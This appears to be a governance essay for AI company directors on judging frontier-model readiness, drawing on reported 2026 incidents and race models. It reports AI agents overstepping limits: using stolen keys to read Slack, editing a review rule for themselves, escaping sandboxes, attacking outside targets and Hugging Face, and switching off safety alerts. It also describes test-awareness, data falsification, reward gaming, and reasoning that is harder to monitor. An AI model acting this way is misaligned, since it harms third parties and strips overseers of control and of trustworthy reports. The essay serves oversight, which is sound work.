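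A director can learn more from the individual cases than from the total. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a rule allowed only reviewed code to go live. Astra edited the rule to allow an exception, then tried to use the exception. A director doesn't need a computer science degree to see what is wrong in these cases, and could read all 34 in an afternoon.

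Thirty-four flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 630 flagged actions daily. The real figure for customers could be higher or lower, and OpenAI warns against reading the simulation as a direct measure of outside use, because customers' work differs from its staff's. A board needs both the rate and the expected volume, because if severe failures per task halve while usage doubles, the number of failures stays the same. A lower total can also hide an increase in one category. Astra was flagged less often overall, but more often for searching for passwords and keys.

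All of these results depend on the model behaving the same way outside the test. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it had recognised a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 41% at one of the model's higher effort settings and 51% at its highest.

Apollo's main result came from a simulated research job, in which Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt spelled out the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That puts the true rate below about one in 6,700, with 95% confidence, but only in those conditions. Apollo judged that such low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo had so little time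 to test it. A director who saw only the 20,000 clean runs would have wrongly taken them as substantial evidence that the model was aligned.

OpenAI has since recommended that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a limit above which further progress must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Directors can ask what that limit is and whether the model under review is below it.

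### Can the company take it back?

Withdrawing a model works only if somebody notices the problem, has the authority to act and has a switch that works. OpenAI found a gap in this process on September 20, 2026, when a model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

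Detection had worked well. OpenAI lost the time between the alert and the stop.

In November OpenAI announced a system called Control Room for its research computers. Each research job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks the number before producing more output. Cancelling the number stops the output within 35 seconds, even if the job does not stop itself. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that all jobs lose permission to run if Control Room breaks down. It adds that OpenAI already had separate ways to take down released models.

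The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, so Control Room would not have resolved September's confusion about whether to give it. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and no count of how often it has stopped a job. A board can get its own evidence by ordering an unannounced drill and timing it from the first alert to the last output.

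Switching a model off can't undo some harms, such as the theft of data or attackers learning of a security flaw. For these harms, the company has to rely on the first three claims. The board should ask management for a list of such harms before the vote.

### OpenAI releases a model at its Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the higher of the company's two thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

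A model counts as Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, the model also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took over the underlying computer.

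The rating does not forbid a release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's did, for three main reasons. It gave the strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. Ordinary users could ask for defensive help, such as code review, but not for working exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse more and overstep less, and it automatically monitored all of the model's tool use.

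Two findings in the system card weaken this case. The first concerns monitoring. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about misbehavior than its predecessor's, and that Astra was much better at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning. UK AISI found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people about half an hour, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take under four minutes. (UK AISI cautions that the estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems before.) A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning leaves less to monitor. OpenAI replied that monitors which also see the model's actions still caught nearly all of the sabotage OpenAI staged, and that the main protection was the model's good behavior, with monitoring as a backup.

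The other finding is that Astra behaved less well in UK AISI's tests than in OpenAI's. OpenAI had given models very hard hacking exercises, with decoy systems nearby that were easier to attack but out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55% of runs at its highest effort, and Astra never did. UK AISI then set Astra similar exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. For example, it tried to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. Astra often asked for permission first, and sometimes carried on after getting only an automated reply.

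Nobody was harmed, since the whole setting was simulated, and Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that it was in a simulation. The result is much less worrying if the model attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. UK AISI did not yet know whether this was the case, and noted that in earlier incidents models from other developers had mistaken parts of a real environment for a simulation before overstepping. In a separate set of tests, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

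OpenAI used a decoy test and UK AISI used a simulation to check nearly the same claim, and they got different results. OpenAI had warned that its result covered only two planted decoys, and it published UK AISI's findings in its own card.

Under OpenAI's formal process, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee has been able to delay launches since 2024, when it reviewed the safety of OpenAI's o1 model, according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. But OpenAI did not mention the committee in *Path to Astra* or in *Safety overview* (2026), its summary of the launch, so the public can't tell whether the committee voted on Astra, asked for more evidence or raised no objection. It may well have done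 its job in private, but a committee that can delay a launch can also approve it by staying silent, and a recorded vote would show what the committee decided.

Later, in October, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports, including Astra's system card. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough". One resignation doesn't show that releasing Astra was a mistake, and Robinson's argument was more about culture than any single launch. But the person who assembles the safety evidence knows where it is weak, and a board should hear from that person before it votes.

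Directors should also check which caveats they had received before the release. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### OpenAI holds back the next one

On September 28 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. CBS News reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not stay well enough within its given scope and authorization, and did not report well enough to users on its work. These shortcomings are worse together, because a user who gets an unreliable report may never learn that the model overstepped.

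Jain also described OpenAI's trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that the model gives up when it runs into difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* describes this as greater persistence, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorized behavior.

Persistence in an agent can be welcome or alarming. Suppose an agent finds that a folder it needs is locked and looks for another way in instead of stopping to report back. That is welcome if the lock is a glitch and alarming if someone locked the folder on purpose. OpenAI saw this persistence in July with an experimental model built to work alone for long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, but this one kept looking for ways around them.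 NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that it found a way to post on the public site GitHub after being told to use only Slack. OpenAI suspended the model's use inside the company, fixed the weaknesses and then resumed use on a limited scale.

The same change in the model may appear as an improvement on the product team's chart and a failure on the safety team's chart. Directors who see the charts at different meetings, or see only the first, will miss this. They should ask to see task completion and unauthorized actions on one page, measured on the same tasks.

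OpenAI could also have been clearer about the standard the model had to meet. Neither CBS News nor Beaumont reports a score or a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell, or how it compared with GPT-6 Astra, which was already in public use. When OpenAI tested how models react to warnings and access barriers, mostly in low-stakes situations, GPT-6 Astra still looked for a way round them in 19% of runs (GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64%). Above all, I would ask management whether the model already on sale meets the standard that the new one failed. If it doesn't, the board also has to decide whether to keep it on sale.

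The SSC's role in this decision is as unclear as its role in the release. Beaumont traces the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and CBS News attributes the decision to the company, but neither mentions the committee. Management may have stopped the model before the committee had anything to decide, which would be a good sign. However, the decision may not be typical. Saying no was easier that week than usual because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and Altman had joined calls for the industry to slow down.

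### Which findings did outsiders check?

A system card mixes results from the developer with results from outsiders, often on the same page. A director can sort them by noting, for each finding, who designed the test, who ran it and who judged the result. Astra's findings sort roughly as follows.

| Finding | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests | OpenAI | Attackers can try repeatedly and adapt |
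| Prompt injections succeed 8.5% of the time in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | One collection of attacks |
| Severe misbehavior is about half as common as before | OpenAI, using its own monitor | Simulated tasks from its own staff |
| Astra rarely falsifies data | Apollo | Three days of testing; the model often recognised the test |
| Astra sometimes attacks targets outside its task | UK AISI | Simulation; the model may have known |
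| The safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk | OpenAI | A judgment about the whole, which no single test can settle |

Outsiders checked parts of the third claim, about staying within instructions, and some of the second. OpenAI drew the overall conclusion itself.

Anthropic's system cards need the same treatment, especially where they compare models. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies on the company's earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. It adds that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning properties. This is a sensible way to save work, and a board has no reason to demand a full investigation of every modest upgrade. But all three judgments are Anthropic's, and a mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5 and to any model the company later compares with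 Opus 5. A director should ask when an outsider last examined the first model in the chain. The director should also question the word "overall", since a model can be weaker on average but stronger at the one thing that matters.

In September Anthropic released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two explains that Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards, which stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The evidence about what the underlying model can do is therefore the same for both, and nearly all the difference in risk comes from the safeguards and who gets access. So the board has two readiness decisions to make, even if one document covers both.

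The definition of a threshold can also change between releases. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz compared that model's card with earlier wording and found that Anthropic had changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model would cross it by significantly helping people who wanted to build such weapons. Now the model has to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading human experts, which is a higher bar. Anthropic described this as a revision in its policy document but as a clarification in the card. It may have good reasons for the new definition, though Mowshowitz doubts them. A director who compares two successive cards can at least see that the meaning of "below the threshold" has changed.

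### Why a vote at launch comes too late

By the time a board votes on a release, the model has existed for weeks or months. It has used tools during training, before anyone knew how it would behave, and staff have often used it for real work. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release does not catch misbehavior during training or internal use. A model inside the company could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers without the public knowing it existed. METR compares AI development with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict rules apply in the laboratory, long before there is a product.

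In January 2025 this was mostly a forecast. Since then, the attack on Hugging Face has resulted from an internal test, and September's escape happened during a training run. In October OpenAI disclosed that its agents, while doing two internal coding tasks, had weakened and switched off alerts in a system meant to flag misbehaving models. OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). A board that reviewed only launches would not have reviewed any of these events.

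OpenAI described its new controls on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The controls divide a model's life into three stages and require a safety review before the model moves to the next.

1. Research. OpenAI trains and tests the model in closed environments. At this point it cannot count on the model to behave well, so it relies on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it sets teams of its own strongest models to try to break out.
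2. Internal deployment. Staff use the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Containment loosens, and more depends on the model's own behavior and on monitors that can step in.
3. External deployment. Customers get the model.

A board that waits for the third stage misses the moment when the model first gets access to the company's own systems. That access exposes them, including the ones that monitor the model.

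The monitoring is now fairly strict. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents broke out, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after studying that incident, and the next one will look different.

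OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves open which decisions reach a director. A board can settle this by naming them in advance: the start of the largest training runs, the first use by staff, any major increase in a model's access, and the public release. Raj reports that research jobs involving agents now need an approved safety case, so much of the paperwork should already exist. But OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration it is still working toward, and a director can find out how far along it is by asking to read two or three.

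Early decisions are also cheaper. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing the risk work before the final training run to keep the burden down. A director who says no before the run is asking for a change of plan, but once the company has spent heavily on training the model and promised it to customers, saying no means asking it to waste that money.

Outside assessors have started at this end as well. Under agreements signed in November, their first studies of OpenAI concentrate on training and internal use, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.)

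### "No model is ever fully ready"

An executive may rightly object that no model could pass all these questions. Testers can't try everything, and a company that waited for certainty would never release anything. Waiting also has drawbacks, since a model that finds security flaws also helps the people who fix them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

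Engineers in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and power generation, deal with this through residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Someone writes down what remains and how large it seems, and a named person with the authority to accept it does so. The answer to "is it ready?" is always no, so the board's question becomes "are we willing to accept this risk?"

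For Astra, such a statement might have read as follows. The findings are OpenAI's, but the date and the conditions are invented.

> In a simulation, about one internal coding task in 1,600 involved an action that the user would strongly object to. We expect customers to see some of these actions. A determined attacker may get past the cyber safeguards. If the model deliberately underperformed in our tests, we would probably not notice. We accept these risks until December 1, for this version only, with exploit development closed to the general public. We will reconsider at once if severe incidents reach twice the predicted rate, or if an outside tester shows that the model attacks real systems it believes to be real.

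A director can disagree with a statement like this more easily than with "the model is ready". It also has an expiry date, so somebody has to review the decision, and it lists in advance what would change it.

OpenAI has published much of the relevant information. It said that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well. It did not say what the limit is. The SSC could ask for a number and record it in the minutes before the next model arrives.

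The comparison with other industries tends to hide that the people who bear a model's residual risk may not have agreed to it. Passengers know they are boarding an aircraft, and regulators have set the standard it must meet, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any such risk when OpenAI's agents attacked it. A board that accepts a risk from a frontier model accepts it mostly on behalf of strangers, so the statement should identify them and describe what the company will do for them if the harm occurs.

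## Do competitors really leave no time for delay?

An executive can accept that a model needs more work and still want to release it now because a rival is about to launch an equally good one. An executive who says "We have no time" is making five claims that directors can check separately.

1. A rival will match the model by a given date. A specialist in competitive intelligence can test this by working out other companies' plans from lawful sources, such as job adverts, chip orders and reports from customers with early access.
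2. Coming second would cost a given sum. Someone who has set prices for business software can estimate how many customers would leave, and how many of those would come back.
3. The proposed delay is long enough to lose that sum. Any director can compare the length of the delay with the rival's expected date.
4. Rivals would not slow down too. This calls for game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.
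5. The world would be worse off if the rival led. A safety researcher who has compared the companies' records can help here, along with a specialist on China if the rival is Chinese.

The first claim can be true and the conclusion still wrong, since a rival may launch next week and take hardly any customers.

### How soon will a rival catch up?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into a single index and records which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks, none for as long as 100 days. So an executive who expects a better model to appear within two months is probably right.

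That model may come from the same company, though. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024 until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company held the lead for more than six months. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, which scored less than half a point higher, although the margin of error on either score is several points. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Directors should therefore ask when another company will have a clearly better model, which usually takes longer than seven weeks.

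Short leads give a company reason both to hurry and to wait. If a model would have led for seven weeks, a four-week delay leaves it only three weeks in the lead, assuming rivals keep to their schedules. But a company that falls behind can recover quickly. OpenAI lost the top place to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and regained it by September at the latest.

The answer also depends a lot on which rival management has in mind. Some of the competition that is hardest to control comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best of these are Chinese.

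| Who trails whom | Ability | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | General | About 4 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI, on a model from June 2026 |
| Chinese models behind US ones | General | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

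UK AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. UK AISI and its US government counterpart, CAISI, both examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

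The leading laboratories are much closer to one another. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in cyber ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic warned that within 6 to 12 months many other companies might have models like Mythos and might release them without similar safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). OpenAI was already level with Anthropic and had its own safeguards, while the companies that might lack similar safeguards were half a year or more away. An executive can make the race sound much more dangerous by implying that those companies are as close as OpenAI, so directors should ask which competitor each date refers to.

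### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. They had some reason to, since the Soviets had tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A US National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960 forecast 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his presidential campaign that year.

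American analysts had seen very few Soviet launchers. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and flights over it ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. So the analysts based their estimates largely on what Soviet industry could build if it tried. The US Air Force, which stood to receive much of the money for closing the gap, gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy did.

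Then satellites began to return photographs of the areas the planes had missed. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number may have been as low as four. The United States had dozens of missiles, so the gap was in its favor. By then Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programs.

A company's view of its rivals can go wrong in the same way. Its staff know roughly how many chips a rival has and can work out what it could train by spring. But the rival may have had a failed training run or held its model back, and it has little reason to announce either. Like Khrushchev, it has good reasons to sound further ahead than it is, because it wants to impress investors and recruits. A board can ask management to mark which parts of its forecast somebody has observed and which parts it has inferred. The board can also record each launch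 date management predicts for a rival next to the actual date. After a year or two, it could see whether management tends to expect rivals' launches too early.

Analysts in 1960 could not have safely assumed that the Soviets had almost nothing, and a board shouldn't assume that about a rival either. But it can ask management for a range of estimates and what evidence would narrow that range.

### What did the pauses of 2026 cost?

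OpenAI slowed its work several times in 2026. After it discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. In August it stopped parts of the work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra slowdown may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

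The largest run restarted on August 28, according to *Path to Astra*. About four weeks later OpenAI paused again, this time halting tool use by its most capable models in training, testing and other work, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch says frontier reinforcement learning resumed on October 1.

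Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause. Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks that models practise on) for several weeks.

Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Anthropic still released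 Claude Opus 4.7 in April, Opus 4.8 in May and Fable 5 in June.

These cases show that a leading company can stop important work for weeks and stay competitive. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing a pause in parts of the model's development. It is much less clear how far the pauses set the companies back. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure, and Anthropic gave none either. OpenAI continued to work on products for customers, according to Fortune (2026), so the effect of the lost training time would appear later, as delays to its next models. The two companies' pauses also came close together, so neither may have fallen far behind the other, whereas a company that paused alone might fall further behind.

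Directors of these companies can get better evidence than the public has. Management knows when each affected run should have started and when it did, how many chips stood idle, and whether any customer left and blamed the delay.

The US government unintentionally tested this in a different way on June 12, when it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred Anthropic from offering the models to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored them on July 1 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), after its best models had been off the market for almost three weeks.

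Opinions differed on how damaging the ban was. Fortune said OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. Before the ban, FutureSearch had forecast that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue would reach $93 billion in May 2027, and its central forecast did not change afterwards. It cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list on the stock market by that month from about 88% to 78%, but Anthropic listed in November 2026.

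This is one forecaster's opinion, given before anyone could measure the loss. A suspension also differs from a late launch because it takes away something customers already use, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* found some of them unhappy about it. But customers may forgive a company more readily when the government is to blame.

Anthropic's third quarter gives a rough idea of how much falling behind affects a company's revenue. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had slipped relative to OpenAI's in practical quality, and he considers its growth that quarter disappointing. Revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and worries about Anthropic's data retention, so it is unclear how much of the slowdown came from weaker models.

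Switching costs explain part of this. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that benchmark leads fade but switching costs last, because customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deep into their systems. Those customers won't leave over a four-week delay, but a new customer who signs with a rival during those weeks may be just as hard to win over later. When management estimates the cost of coming second, it should give separate figures for existing customers and for those still choosing.

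### Working out whether to wait

A board can put these estimates together in one line. Delay pays when

p × q × H > c × d

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, q is the chance that the extra time leads to a fix, H is the harm the fault would do, c is the cost of each week's delay and d is the number of weeks. Take some invented figures: a 5% chance of a fault, a 40% chance of fixing it, harm of $10 billion, and a cost of $30 million a week for four weeks.

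0.05 × 0.40 × $10 billion = $200 million

$30 million × 4 = $120 million

Waiting is worth $80 million more than it costs. It would break even if a week's delay cost $50 million, so directors only need to know whether the cost is above or below that figure.

The loss from delay could well exceed $50 million a week. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week, and $50 million is less than 4% of that. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a four-week delay would give up about $517 million in sales, and waiting would pay only if the harm exceeded about $26 billion. An executive who quotes the whole $1.3 billion overstates the loss, because the older models would continue to sell. Lost sales also exceed lost profit, unless the company must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it.

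The chance of a serious flaw matters just as much. In the earlier example about the value of management's word, that chance was 8.6% after management had called a model ready, and 3% after an independent test had agreed. The four-week delay would save an expected $344 million at 8.6%, but only $120 million at 3%, which is exactly what it would cost. So a good independent test may let a company launch on time.

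The length of the delay is also a choice. Testers usually find the easiest problems first, so each extra week tends to add less. Suppose that the chance of finding and fixing the fault rises like this:

| Delay | Chance of a fix | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 30% | $150 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| 4 weeks | 40% | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |
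| 8 weeks | 45% | $225 million | $240 million | −$15 million |

In this example, a two-week delay is better than either an immediate launch or an eight-week delay. An executive who compares only the other two options would correctly conclude that launching immediately is better than waiting eight weeks, but would still give the board bad advice by leaving out the two-week delay.

The result changes if most of the harm falls on others. Suppose that outsiders bear nine-tenths of the $10 billion and can't recover it. The company then expects to save only $20 million by waiting, which still costs it $120 million. Shareholders gain from releasing the model without waiting, even though people as a whole lose. With these figures, the company would have to bear at least 60% of the harm for waiting to cover its cost. A finance team will normally count only the company's share, so directors should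 also ask for a calculation that counts all the harm. OpenAI's directors, who may consider only the mission on safety questions, have no reason to use the calculation limited to the company's share.

The result can also change in management's favor if letting a rival lead has risks of its own. With the original figures, waiting is better by $80 million. That advantage would disappear if the delay raised the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.8 percentage points. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the delay gives the rival the lead, and that the rival's leading would make the disaster 2 percentage points more likely. The added risk is then 0.5 points, or $50 million in expected losses, so waiting is still better by $30 million. But if the delay were certain to give the rival the lead, the expected losses would be $200 million and the company should launch.

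H should include only harm that the delay could prevent. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received them, at about $1,000 each. Attackers who can download that model don't need to wait for a closed one, so holding back a closed model would do little to prevent this harm.

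This arithmetic suits harms that a company could pay for. If the fault might kill a great many people, a board should not base its decision on a few hundred million dollars of revenue, and it has good reason to wait even when the calculation slightly favors going ahead.

### What a race does to safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of companies racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

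Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

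s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

Safety, s, is capped at 1 even when the formula gives more. The formula describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because ability then matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

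| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any ability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' abilities. The leader then sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.2 ahead accepts 80%. These percentages illustrate the pattern and are not forecasts. A leader that wrongly believes its rival is close would cut safety just as far, so an exaggerated report about a competitor is itself dangerous.

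Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with a finish line, but frontier AI development hasn't worked that way so far, since the lead has changed hands repeatedly. That could change if AI systems become good enough at building their successors for a small lead to grow by itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes such self-improvement the core of the business plan in its prospectus and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. An executive who relies on this argument should have to explain why this particular release is close to the point where a small lead would grow by itself.

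The models also assume that safety always reduces speed, but skimping on safety can slow a company down too. OpenAI lost weeks of research because its containment had failed. The teams in the models cannot make agreements either, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust, joint projects and agreements could move real teams away from the equilibrium.

Rival AI companies did slow down in 2026. OpenAI paused in the summer, Anthropic paused soon after, and in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Each company was responding mainly to its own problems, so these decisions don't prove that one will wait if another does. But Anthropic writes that it began the investigation that uncovered its own break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A company that publishes bad news about its own models may lead its rivals to look for the same fault, and to pause when they find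 it.

### The argument over pacing

By September, several industry leaders were calling for slower AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

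Staff had already made a similar case. Many Anthropic employees, including some senior leaders, had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, said its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

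Pachocki also acknowledged that faster development could produce systems that protect power grids and other critical infrastructure from AI attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. If attackers will have strong models within months anyway, defenders need theirs first. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, which a company can do while delaying the general release.

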